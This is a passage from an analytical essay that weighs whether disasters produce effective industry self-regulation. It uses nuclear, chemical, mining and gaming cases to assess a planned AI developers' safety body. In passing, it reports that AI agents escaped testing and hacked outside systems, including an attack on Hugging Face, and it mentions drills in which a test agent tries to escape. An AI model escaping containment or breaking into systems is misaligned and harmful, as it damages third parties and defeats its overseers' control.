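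It is a better argument for a supervised body than for a purely private one. FINRA can also pay market salaries and revise its rules, and the SEC oversees it. Google and Hassabis both asked for federal supervision, and Amodei had gone further and asked for a federal agency. None of them had proposed the unsupervised version that their companies were planning by the end of September, which is best understood as a fallback after the administration declined to take part.

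Critics doubt that the companies can be trusted to regulate themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" and told Rugaber and colleagues that incidents like those of the summer would have greater consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal, who heads the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wanted legal liability and regulation, arguing that the race between developers harms the public. Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, have also argued that self-regulation will not be enough.

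The July evidence supports these critics. On the day of the White House meeting, Basu notes, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI had the information it needed, but nobody had the power to make it act. Two of the accord's layers, the internal team and the directors' committee, would help only if they had that power. At Peach Bottom, INPO's private warnings to the plant's owner achieved little until the federal regulator shut the reactors.

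Google's plan for the new body covers frontier risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and leaves the everyday harms of chatbots mostly to existing law. Tech Policy Press objects that this division helps Google decide "what counts as an AI problem". Some division is sensible, since a small staff of weapons experts has little to offer a parent worried about a teenager's chatbot. But the Frontier Model Forum limited its scope in a similar way, and the failures that most angered the public then fell outside that scope.

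Opposition also comes from people who think the danger is exaggerated. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology, and Sacks treated the companies' signatures as proof that they had accepted responsibility. These opponents see the accord as a way to avoid regulation. That does not make it worthless, since the video game publishers also set up their ratings to avoid a law. But the publishers were under pressure from a senator with a bill and a deadline, whereas the president had just told the AI companies that he wanted no restrictions.

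### The antitrust objection

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to his larger rivals writing them.

He has a point about cost. If a year of audits and testing cost $20 million, that would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, but 10 per cent for one with revenue of $200 million. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier and give independent experts and open-source developers seats on the board, which would meet part of the objection. But a small company would lose the exemption and have to bear the cost once its model was good enough to compete with the leaders.

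In antitrust cases, American courts take this kind of complaint seriously even when the rules concern safety. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978, holding that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. An agreement among AI developers to slow down would face a similar difficulty, because rivals would be agreeing to produce less.

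Companies can also use cooperation on safety to avoid making improvements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay introducing the controls, since no company would install better equipment before the others. The companies settled without admitting the charge.

Penalties create a separate problem, because a private body's strongest penalty is usually to persuade others not to deal with an offender. The New York Stock Exchange once had the private telephone lines between Harold Silver, a Texas securities dealer, and New York brokers disconnected without giving him a reason or a hearing. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that even an exchange with a legal duty to police its members could not cut off an outsider in this way without a fair procedure. The Authority would run a greater legal risk if it asked cloud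 companies to refuse service to a developer that failed its tests, because no statute gives it such a duty.

A 2004 law gives standards bodies some protection in antitrust cases. Courts must weigh the benefits of their standards as well as the harm to competition, and a body that notifies the government in advance pays only actual damages if it loses, rather than triple damages. But the law covers only bodies with open and balanced procedures, and it does not protect the companies that take part in them. A body founded by three rivals would have to open up considerably to qualify.

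Federal supervision would remove much of this antitrust risk. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that some restrictions on the sale of mutual funds were exempt from antitrust law because Congress had put the SEC in charge of them. A new federal law might give the AI companies the same protection, but the stalled executive order probably would not have, since a president cannot repeal an antitrust statute. The Authority's two most obvious gaps are therefore connected, because without a government supervisor it has good legal reasons to avoid the penalties that would make it effective. The companies have reportedly chosen testing, incident reports and auditor certification, which are much safer legally.

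### California and the European Union

Governments outside Washington have targeted individual companies. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

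Since August the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption in the EU's law covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the law applies to models only once they are on the market, and not during testing, when the agents escaped.

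These cases could supply the penalties that the accord and the planned Authority lack. A large fine or judgment would give every developer, including those that join neither, a stronger financial reason to be careful, but it would not necessarily make them more willing to cooperate. Each case concerns a company's own incidents, so a developer with a clean record could conclude that its best protection is to focus on its own safety. Lawyers may also advise companies to tell rivals less about their near misses. Fear of lawsuits has reduced this kind of sharing in offshore drilling.

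### Founding disaster or warning shot?

OpenAI called the July break-in a warning shot, and judged by the harm it caused, it was one. It did far less damage than the Three Mile Island accident. Neither killed anyone, but the accident destroyed a reactor and made people fear for their lives.

The break-ins also did not threaten the industry's survival. American utilities were cancelling reactors in 1979. In the week of the White House accord, by contrast, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while warning buyers that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

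The two industries differ more in what their members had agreed to than in how fast they moved. The utilities incorporated INPO within about seven months of the accident. The AI companies confirmed their plan after two months, and a launch in February 2027 would match the utilities' pace. But INPO's founders planned from the start to inspect every nuclear plant in the country, and most utilities had joined within a year. In late September, three companies backed the AI plan. Meta and xAI had signed the accord, which is a much smaller step than opening their laboratories to a common inspector.

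The AI industry shows some of the attitude that made INPO possible. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the break-ins had happened to it, which is close to the nuclear executives' belief that each was a hostage of the others. His company's later decision to delay a training run suggests he meant it. But INPO's founders also faced a regulator that was issuing orders faster than they could carry them out, and most AI developers have not felt that kind of pressure from Washington since July.

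The break-in has therefore not been a founding disaster so far. The companies were already planning a common body before it happened, and the plan that followed was weaker than their original one. Its clearest effects have been a voluntary accord, one lawsuit and two possible European investigations. If the Authority opens with inspectors and real penalties, the break-in will be part of the reason, along with Mythos, the export controls and the work Google had done by June.

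## How long the effect of a disaster lasts

An industry that founds a strong self-regulatory body after a frightening disaster may stop supporting it once people feel safe again. In the earlier ten-firm example, a shared scheme was worthwhile as long as each firm thought a rival's accident would cost it more than about $56 million. Suppose a disaster raises that estimate to $200 million, and each quiet year lowers it by a fifth. During the sixth year the estimate falls below $56 million, and the firms again see the scheme as a waste of money, although the danger has not changed.

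The rate of decline in that example is invented, but researchers have measured how quickly organisations relax after real accidents.

### Coal mines

*These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) tested whether American coal mines became safer after fatal accidents, using data on 20,864 mines and 938 fatal incidents between 1983 and 2006. According to a summary by Madsen's university, BYU, a fatal accident lowered the chance of another at the same mine by about 85 per cent over the next two years. The effect then faded, and about five years after the accident the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident lowered the chance of a fatal one by just 7 per cent, and only for a year.

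A fatal accident also lowered the risk at other mines across the country, but only by 2.5 to 3 per cent, much less than at the mine where it happened. This effect grew in the third and fourth years, probably because regulation had tightened, and then tapered off.

The 85 per cent figure is less certain than it looks, because fatal accidents are rare. An average mine has one every 250 years. If these mines were average, they would have had another seven or eight fatal accidents between them in the two years after the first, and a fall of 85 per cent would leave about one. Dangerous mines would have had more, but the estimate probably still rests on few accidents.

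Madsen could not tell from his data why the effect of an accident fades, but he suggests the cause is staff turnover, which was 37 per cent a year. If everyone was equally likely to leave, only about a tenth of the people who remembered an accident would still work at the mine five years later, which fits well with how quickly the effect faded.

*Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) covers a later period, 2000 to 2014, and examines what happened at other mines in the same state after a disaster that killed at least five people. In the second year, deaths per hour worked at these mines fell by 83 per cent and less severe accidents by 17 per cent. Government inspectors had not increased their scrutiny of these mines, so the operators seem to have acted out of fear of an accident or its consequences.

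The two studies' findings on single deaths differ. Gowrisankaran and colleagues found no significant change in severe accidents at a mine after one of its workers died, although less severe accidents fell by 14 per cent. Their sample included only five disasters. The evidence that mines become safer after a bad accident is reasonably good, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and only Madsen followed mines long enough to see it disappear.

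The later study does help to explain why managers who no longer expect an accident would relax safety to recover lost output. In the second year after a disaster, output per hour fell by 11 per cent. Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimate that this cost at least $4.76 for each hour worked, while the extra safety was worth $1.87.

### How attention drifts

In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) argue that organisations shift their focus back and forth between safety and other goals. They based the theory on the losses of the American space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

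Polidoro explains how the effect fades in UT Austin News' *On Challenger Anniversary, We Need to do Better Remembering Lessons* (2016). NASA managers launched Challenger although some staff had concerns about its O-rings, the seals in its booster rockets. After it exploded, NASA hired more safety staff, gave them higher status and tightened its procedures. As years passed without another accident, the precautions began to look excessive, and known faults came to seem normal. Politicians, regulators and the press had moved on to other problems, so there was less outside pressure to keep the precautions. Managers turned back to launch schedules and costs. By then, most organisations are also losing the people who remember the accident and bringing in executives with other priorities.

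The three researchers then tested the theory on 146 drug companies. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of them had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as withdrawing a drug for safety reasons or having to add a prominent warning to its label. Afterwards these companies applied for fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more papers linked to new clinical trials. This extra caution declined over time.

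This pattern fits the theory, but patents and papers measure a company's attention rather than its safety. A company that has just lost a profitable drug may file fewer patents because it has less money, and run more trials because the regulator asks for them. The drug study supports the idea that attention drifts, but Madsen's study is better evidence that the drift makes accidents more likely.

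Failure seems to teach more durable lessons than success. A study of more than 4,600 rocket launches, described in strategy+business, found that organisations that had experienced failed launches were less likely to fail later. Liu and Triantis report in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors* that the same research found that knowledge gained from failure faded more slowly than knowledge gained from success. In their own computer simulation of learning and forgetting, firms that concentrate on safety make fewer errors and so learn less from failure. The simulation uses no new data, but it points to a difficulty for a successful self-regulator, which prevents the accidents that would remind its members why they need it.

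### Davis-Besse

Nuclear operators had much better safeguards against forgetting a disaster than coal mines did, but those safeguards failed at one plant 23 years after Three Mile Island. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the audit office of Congress, reports that cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through the six-inch lid, probably over several years. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the water in. The lining was not designed to withstand the pressure, and it had already bulged and begun to crack. If it had burst and the back-up systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

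The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was the site of an earlier warning in 1977, when a valve stuck open 18 months before the same thing happened at Three Mile Island.

The federal regulator, the NRC, missed the corrosion partly because it considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a "good performer", and so inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. Its inspectors had seen boric acid on the lid and in clogged air monitors but did not realise what it meant. The agency had known for several years that cracking and corrosion could affect safety at such plants, but did not consider them an immediate concern. In 2001, after another plant found cracked tubes, the NRC asked operators to check theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled in March, and they settled on mid-February. The NRC allowed this although its own estimate of the risk was above the level it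 normally accepted, and GAO's consultants thought even that estimate was too low.

INPO evaluated every plant about once every two years, so it almost certainly visited Davis-Besse while the lid was corroding. Its reports are secret, so outsiders cannot tell what its inspectors noticed, but INPO did not get the company to find the hole. One of INPO's main jobs was to spread relevant experience among plants, and an NRC task force later blamed the plant, the nuclear industry and the NRC itself for not adequately reviewing such experience.

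Two years later, INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) listed Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Davis-Besse among the events that had shaped the industry's attitude to safety. It described a pattern in recent cases in which "over time, problems crept in", and urged plants to encourage the belief that "it can happen here".

INPO may also have grown lenient in its ratings. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reported in 2011 that INPO had last given a plant its worst rating, 5, in the late 1980s, so Davis-Besse never received a 5 for its corrosion, either before or after it was discovered. This is consistent with leniency but does not prove it, because most plants had improved greatly since the 1980s and Davis-Besse was already shut when the damage was found.

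One plant's failure does not show that the whole industry had forgotten Three Mile Island. The reactor fleet was running far more reliably than in 1979, and the discovery prompted a strong response. Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years, and according to the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*, FirstEnergy paid a fine of more than $5 million and had to change the plant's safety culture before restarting. The NRC also ordered more thorough examinations of reactor lids at other plants. The near miss thus renewed the industry's caution without hurting anyone, but the plant was lucky that the lining held.

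### Reactor start-ups and INPO

Every American utility with a nuclear plant is still a member of INPO. Its newest problem is with companies that did not exist in 1979. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. The companies were hurrying to meet the government's goal of starting fission in the pilot reactors by 4 July.

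The most detailed objection came from an adviser to Aalo Atomics, who said that INPO's model was developed around large reactors and that applying it to small ones raised questions. He thought it too early to commit before the NRC had decided how it would oversee commercial microreactors. In the meantime, Aalo would use INPO's best practices without accepting its framework. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said more bluntly that new companies object because they question any cost that does not directly help them make money and have never seen INPO's benefits for themselves.

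Jeff Place, a vice-president of INPO, whose board consists mostly of utility executives, warned in reply that the whole industry was at risk if the nuclear community did not come together. INPO's founders had used the same argument. But Place also argued that membership saves money, because even a simple emergency shutdown costs a plant about $10 million. He accepted that INPO's methods had developed around conventional reactors, and said it was inviting newcomers onto a committee to help adapt them. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with five others. Oklo, another company in the pilot, hoped to join the supplier programme within the year.

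Aalo's objection is partly reasonable. Many of these companies have only designs, so INPO has no control rooms to inspect. Their reluctance is weaker evidence of decline than an existing member's departure would be. But using INPO's advice while avoiding its inspectors is free riding, since an accident at a start-up's reactor would hurt every utility. The financial argument may persuade the newcomers more than the old fear does. Insurers will strengthen that argument, because they refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

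Meanwhile, the regulator may be repeating an old mistake. Camacho reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer plant inspections. Davis-Besse had also received fewer inspections because of its good reputation.

### The chemical industry's advisory panel

In 1989 the American chemical association set up a Public Advisory Panel of outsiders to comment on Responsible Care. Partridge, who joined the panel in 1994, describes its decline in *Corporate Self-Regulation*. The panel usually met for three days four times a year at first, but from 1997 it met for half as long, two days three times a year. Officials increasingly showed it finished policies rather than drafts. The panel kept criticising the association's lobbying, and in December 2000 the association told members that it was closing the panel. A successor, the Leadership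 Dialogue, lasted until 2006.

Partridge thinks the main cause was that the executives who had founded Responsible Care were retiring and more defensive, profit-minded people were replacing them, as the research on forgetting would predict. He also suspects a political motive, because the association telephoned the members just after the Supreme Court decided the presidential election for George W. Bush, whose administration was expected to be friendlier to the industry. He has no direct evidence of that motive, and he was a critic who had lost his seat. If he is right about it, the association was responding as much to a weaker threat of regulation as to a fading memory of the disaster.

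The rest of the programme did not decline in the same way. In 2002 the association required certification by outside auditors, a much more demanding step than listening to a panel with no research budget and no power over any plant. By the four tests of substance, Responsible Care was stronger 18 years after Bhopal than it had been after five. Fear of terrorist attacks on chemical plants after September 2001 may have helped. Still, a scheme can evidently become stricter long after its founding disaster, even while its leaders grow less willing to hear criticism of their politics.

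### What can replace memory

A safety scheme that the US Navy set up after a disaster has kept working for much longer than five years. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost a submarine to non-combat causes about every three years. In 1963, the nuclear submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard after a pipe joint failed. Within 54 days, the Navy had set up SUBSAFE, a system to certify that its submarines could keep water out and recover from flooding. When the oil spill commission reported in 2011, no SUBSAFE-certified submarine had been lost.

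SUBSAFE does not depend on anyone remembering the Thresher. The managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third office enforces the rules. Each submarine must stay certified throughout its life. The Navy is a single organisation with no competitors, so it could impose this system on itself far more easily than rival firms could. Better technology must also have prevented some losses.

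INPO gained similar supports within about five years through its links to training rules and insurance, before fear from the 1979 accident faded. The electric utilities did not gain such supports after the 1965 blackout, and their standards were still unenforceable when the 2003 blackout occurred.

Insurance can influence even managers who have forgotten the danger. In the ten-firm example, a firm that installs safeguards ends up $5 million a year worse off but saves its rivals $18 million. A mutual insurer that covered a third of the rivals' losses would save $6 million of that and could take it off the firm's premium. The firm would then be $1 million ahead, whatever its managers believed. But insurers can also stop paying attention to a danger. Cyber insurers began refusing customers without basic protections only after ransomware claims had risen sharply.

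| Substitute for memory | Could a body founded without a disaster have it from the start? |
|---|---|
| Routine inspection | Yes, if members agree; UL inspected factories without an electrical disaster to prompt it |
| Training | Yes, though at first it would have to teach from near misses and other industries' accidents |
| Insurance terms | Only if insurers can estimate the losses, or a law makes firms share them |
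| Licences | Only with government help, though suppliers or customers can refuse to deal with offenders |
| Smaller accidents | It cannot plan them, but it can collect reports of them and stage drills |

Smaller accidents alone are a weak substitute for a major disaster. American coal mines had about 39 fatal incidents a year in Madsen's data, so managers constantly heard of deaths elsewhere, but individual mines still returned to their old level of risk. Accident reports help more when somebody makes members act on them, as INPO does with its most serious warnings. The AI developers' planned standards body would have plenty of material for such reports after the break-ins of 2026, and it could also require drills in which a test agent tries to escape.

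Inspection and training need only the members' consent, but a body that was not founded in response to a disaster may struggle to get and keep that consent. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after 29 months, but its leaders were growing more worried about AI during that time, so fading fear was not the reason. A contract that obliged members to admit inspectors for a fixed number of years would protect inspection if members became less afraid or competition increased.

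## Whether disasters cause effective self-regulation

The table lists the main cases. "Already" in the last two columns means before the disaster, or before the scheme began if no disaster came first.

| Body or industry | Disaster first? | Tests passed | Strong regulator already? | Shared liability already? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Yes | All four | Yes | Yes |
| Responsible Care, US, before 2002 | Yes | Improvement, on accidents only | Partly | No |
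| Responsible Care, Canada | Yes | Standards and inspection; improvement probable | Partly | No |
| Center for Offshore Safety | Yes | Inspection, in part | Partly | No |
| NERC, 1968–2007 | Yes | None | No | No |
| NERC since 2007 | Yes | Standards, inspection and penalties | No; the 2005 law supplied the powers | No |
| Bangladesh Accord | Yes | Standards, inspection and penalties; improvement probable | No | No |
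| Software and security firms | Yes | No such body | No | No |
| UL | No electrical one | Standards, inspection and penalties; improvement probable | No | Yes, through insurers |
| ESRB | No | All four | No | No |
| Gene-splicing guidelines | No | Standards; penalties from a funder | No | No |
| DNA manufacturers' consortium | No | Standards | No | No |
| Payment card standard | No | Standards and penalties; inspection of larger firms | No | No |
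| Climate Challenge | No | None | No | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | None | No | No |

Three of the eight rows with a disaster (38 per cent) describe a body that passes at least three tests, as do two of the seven without one (29 per cent). The bodies are INPO, today's NERC and the Accord in the first group, and UL and the ESRB in the second. If today's NERC is excluded because it got its powers from a statute, the count is two of seven in each group. If the Accord and UL are also excluded because both mainly control other companies' factories or products, the count is one of six in each group.

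The counts are equal, though INPO's fame might lead readers to expect a large gap. This does not prove that disasters make no difference, because the cases are not a random sample and reclassifying one row would change the result.

### Necessary, sufficient or only helpful

Effective self-regulation does not require a disaster, since the ESRB passes all four tests and no disaster came before it. But no voluntary body in the table that deals with a rare and possibly catastrophic danger had both outside inspection and its own penalties before its industry suffered a disaster. Only four groups test this narrower claim: geneticists, nuclear operators before 1979, DNA manufacturers and AI developers. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and two of those groups could still become counterexamples.

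A disaster is also not sufficient for effective self-regulation. The NotPetya cyberattack did not lead to an inspectorate, and the body that the oil industry set up after Deepwater Horizon cannot punish anyone.

The remaining claim is that a disaster makes effective self-regulation more likely. No single case can refute this, so the argument depends on comparing how often industries develop effective self-regulation with and without a disaster. Two errors are common in that comparison.

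### Selection on the outcome

Most hazardous industries old enough to study have had at least one disaster, including railways, shipping, mining, aviation, chemicals and oil. Disasters would therefore come before most successful industry bodies even if they had no effect, and they come before most of the failures too. Studying only the successful bodies is selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because they had the result one wants to explain. A study like this will find a disaster before most of the successes, but it can't show whether the disasters contributed to them.

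Gizmodo's *Flying is safe thanks to data and cooperation* recommends the Commercial Aviation Safety Team as a model for AI companies. In the team, American airlines, manufacturers and officials study safety data together. It began in the late 1990s, after several fatal crashes. But airliners had also crashed in every earlier decade, so an aviation body founded in any of them, effective or not, would have followed a crash.

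The method also hides counterexamples. An industry that regulates itself well early on may never have a disaster, and then few people study it. Those who do may decide the danger was never serious, as most experts now think about gene splicing.

Reputation further distorts the choice of cases. In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care with Lenox and with Barnett, calls the programme a success "from a financial perspective". Because members did not cut pollution faster than non-members, he worries that such bodies "may gain undue credence with stakeholders and regulators". A scheme that reassured people after a famous disaster is more likely to be listed as a success, whether or not it improved safety.

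### How a confounder can create the pattern

Studying failures as well as successes solves only part of the problem. Suppose a researcher studies 40 industries, including some with weak self-regulatory bodies or none. Only ten have both a strong government regulator and shared liability, so that each firm must help pay for the others' accidents.

| | Industries | Built a strong body | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
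| Strong regulator and shared liability, disaster | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Strong regulator and shared liability, no disaster | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Other industries, disaster | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Other industries, no disaster | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| **All industries with a disaster** | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| **All industries without a disaster** | 20 | 1 | 5% |

Four of the five strong bodies followed a disaster, and 20 per cent of industries that had a disaster built a strong body, compared with 5 per cent of those that did not. But disasters make no difference once industries are grouped by whether they have a strong regulator and shared liability. Half the industries with both build a strong body, whether or not they have had a disaster, and none of the industries without them do.

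The misleading gap appears because disasters were twice as common in the first group (80 per cent against 40 per cent). That difference is realistic, since dangerous industries have more accidents and governments regulate them more closely.

The example also shows that the opposite conclusion may depend on a single industry. Only two industries with a strong regulator and shared liability had no disaster, and one of them built a strong body. If it had not, the rates among industries with those two features would be 50 per cent after a disaster and zero without one, and the disaster would look essential.

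The comparison within groups is also fair only if the regulator and the shared liability existed before the disaster. Suppose four of the eight industries gained both because of their disasters. Without the disasters, those four would have built nothing, so the disasters caused about two of the four strong bodies, and the comparison within groups would miss this. The problem applies to NERC, because Congress made its standards enforceable in response to the 2003 blackout. It applies less to nuclear power, where federal licensing and shared liability both came before Three Mile Island.

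### Which confounders are real

The best evidence on how regulators affect self-regulation comes from pollution control. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that had promised to regulate themselves were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through.

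These results complicate the usual story that disasters lead to effective self-regulation, because a disaster tends to bring both closer inspection and louder threats, which Short and Toffel found have opposite effects. A disaster also tends to direct attention to the worst firms, which in their study were the least likely to keep their promises. Peach Bottom fits that last finding, since private warnings achieved little there until the government closed the plant.

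Video game publishers acted under threat of a bill and still followed through, which seems to contradict the finding about threats. But shops and console makers penalised unrated games, so publishers had a reason to comply after the bill died. Short and Toffel studied individual facilities under one pollution law, so their work is only indirect evidence about industry bodies. It is still a good reason to think that steady inspection matters more than one frightening event.

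Customers can provide similar pressure without a disaster. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied firms in China that held certificates under ISO management standards. The firms chose how fully to comply based on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected customers to impose. The certificate alone was therefore weak evidence of what happened in the factory. The American chemical distributors accepted inspections because of similar customer pressure.

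*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business summary of research across several industries, puts direct sanctions for firms that break the rules first among the conditions for success. The summary also draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for studying how people manage shared resources. One of her examples is the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule of 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half the money. Overgrazing is visible every summer, so the villagers did not need a catastrophe to learn how a neighbour with too many cows could harm them. Fire insurers learned from frequent losses in the same way.

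The evidence that shared liability independently causes effective self-regulation is weaker. Trout points out that reactor operators had to insure one another from 1975 but built neither a mutual insurer nor an effective self-regulator until after Three Mile Island. The 1975 scheme collected money only after an accident, whereas members of the later mutual insurer paid premiums in advance. Shared liability may therefore influence managers only when it adds to their current expenses.

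Broader trends can also be a confounder. Lenox describes environmental self-regulation spreading over about two decades, in the United States and abroad, as rules tightened and consumers became more active. American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care during that period, so some of what looks like a delayed response to Bhopal may have been part of this wider trend.

### The best case for causation

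Comparing the same industry before and after a disaster avoids many of these problems, and nuclear power is the best example. The industry already had a regulator, shared liability and two serious warnings before Three Mile Island, but the utilities incorporated INPO only after the accident, within about seven months.

The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. Commercial reactors had operated in the United States since the late 1950s. If the utilities had been equally likely to found INPO in any month of the first 30 years, the chance that they would do so in the seven months after the accident was about 2 per cent (7 in 360). The true chance was still small, but somewhat higher, because the need for such a body grew with the number of reactors.

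The participants' statements support the same conclusion. INPO's first chairman traced the idea to the accident about a year after it happened, which was too early for a legend to have formed. Founders have reason to tell a dramatic story, however, so their actions are better evidence. When Three Mile Island's owner later sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge. According to Trout, the two sides abruptly settled under pressure from other nuclear plant owners, who feared more bad publicity. Those owners evidently believed that another company's disgrace could hurt them. The episode also shows that an industry can use the same peer pressure to hide its failures from the public.

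The argument is weaker for other industries. The Bangladesh Accord and Canada's compulsory version of Responsible Care also followed their disasters within weeks, but in each case a plan already existed, so the disaster may have mainly affected when the industry acted. Timing can still matter a great deal, because a strong body set up ten years earlier can prevent accidents during those years.

Trout suggests that when a danger is rare, the company that moves fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates it, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. On this account, a disaster can achieve what a warning cannot because it corrects every company's estimate, including the fastest mover's.

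Disasters probably cause some strong self-regulation, but mostly where other conditions are already in place. The evidence for this effect is good for nuclear power, moderate for Bangladesh and Canada, and poor for industries in general. Three Mile Island changed how utilities behaved, but they already depended on federal licences, and cyberattacks had no such effect on software companies, which did not need those licences.

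### Stretching the word "disaster"

The claim that effective self-regulation needs a disaster cannot be disproved if its defenders can decide afterwards what counts as one. No disaster preceded the ESRB, no electrical disaster preceded UL, and geneticists had faced no epidemic. But a defender could count the Senate hearings that damaged the publishers' public image, the great fires of Chicago and Boston that UL's insurer backers remembered, and the telephone call about a monkey virus that frightened geneticists. Almost every organisation has some alarming event in its past, so a defender could dismiss almost any counterexample this way.

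Defining disasters this broadly makes the claim impossible to refute and useless for prediction. If a Senate hearing or an alarming telephone call counts as a disaster, then so do thousands of events that led to nothing. In the example of the 40 industries, if the broader definition gives every industry a disaster, the share of industries with a strong body after a disaster falls from 20 per cent to 12.5 per cent (five of 40), and no industry without a disaster is left for comparison.

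Conversely, defenders can say that NotPetya or the CrowdStrike outage was not a real disaster because no strong body followed. Setting a threshold in advance would prevent this, whether it was based on deaths, financial loss, the number of people who fled their homes, or how long the event stayed in the news. Any threshold low enough to include Three Mile Island, which killed nobody, will probably also include several cyber incidents, and so make disasters look less effective. A threshold based only on deaths would exclude Three Mile Island, which is the best evidence for the claim.

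### Does this history apply to AI companies?

Many researchers think so. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear governance, finds that work on domestic AI safety rules often borrows from nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance, and calls this work "quite optimistic". The borrowed ideas include making developers show that their risks stay below a set limit, and deciding in advance which mishaps they must report.

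Morgan Simpson, Alejandro Ortega and Robert Trager take this approach in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They chose aviation and nuclear power because industry groups had been key to improving safety there. They draw four lessons from each, which they use to make five recommendations for industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum and two for national regulators. Their approach is a sensible way to learn what a good group does once it exists, but it cannot show whether companies will create one without a disaster, because both industries had disasters and both are successes.

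In the October 2026 opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj argues that AI companies can act before they lose credibility and face legal consequences, and that the nuclear industry offers a blueprint for doing so. Bhardwaj writes that the largest AI firms increasingly understand that they are hostages of one another.

The term "hostages" comes from nuclear power, but Bhardwaj gives it a different meaning. Reactor operators feared one another's accidents, so each had a reason to pay for inspecting the others. In Bhardwaj's account, if one AI firm pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel compelled to follow, and the resulting race gives each firm a reason to be less careful. AI companies may well be hostages in both senses, and their behaviour would then depend on whether they fear a rival's accident more than falling behind. Since July 2026 they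 have shown some of each fear. One company has delayed a model, and the three leaders have been planning a common body without penalties.

The conditions that helped INPO are also mostly missing for AI. The United States has no standing AI regulator like the nuclear one. Tech Policy Press' *The world has arms control regimes* notes that the new laws in California, New York and the European Union do not specifically address Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal tests for weapons-related abilities. Even so, Axios reported in July that fears about hacking had forced officials in Washington to improvise regulation twice that summer, first for Anthropic's models and then for OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

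AI companies therefore face occasional, unpredictable threats but little routine inspection. Short and Toffel's results suggest this is close to the worst combination for getting firms to keep their promises. The White House accord of September did not change this because it has no effective enforcement, as Steinbock (2026) complained in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*.

Shared liability does not exist either, and even a single developer's liability is hard to establish. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that many developers disclose too little about their safety measures and tests for outsiders to verify their claims or decide who is responsible for harm. Thomas adds that developers will worry too little about lawsuits over a catastrophe because they could not pay the damages.

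An AI accident might also not frighten AI companies the way Three Mile Island frightened the utilities. Trout discusses "charity hazard", in which firms take less care because they expect the government to rescue them. Politicians of both American parties increasingly treat AI as vital to the economy and national security. If an accident would bring support rather than closure, developers have less reason to police one another. Trout also considers the opposite outcome, a public backlash that sets the industry back for a generation, and notes that the more likely one outcome is, the less likely the other is. Nobody knows which would follow an AI catastrophe, but the companies' incentive to police one another may depend more on which they expect than on which would actually happen.

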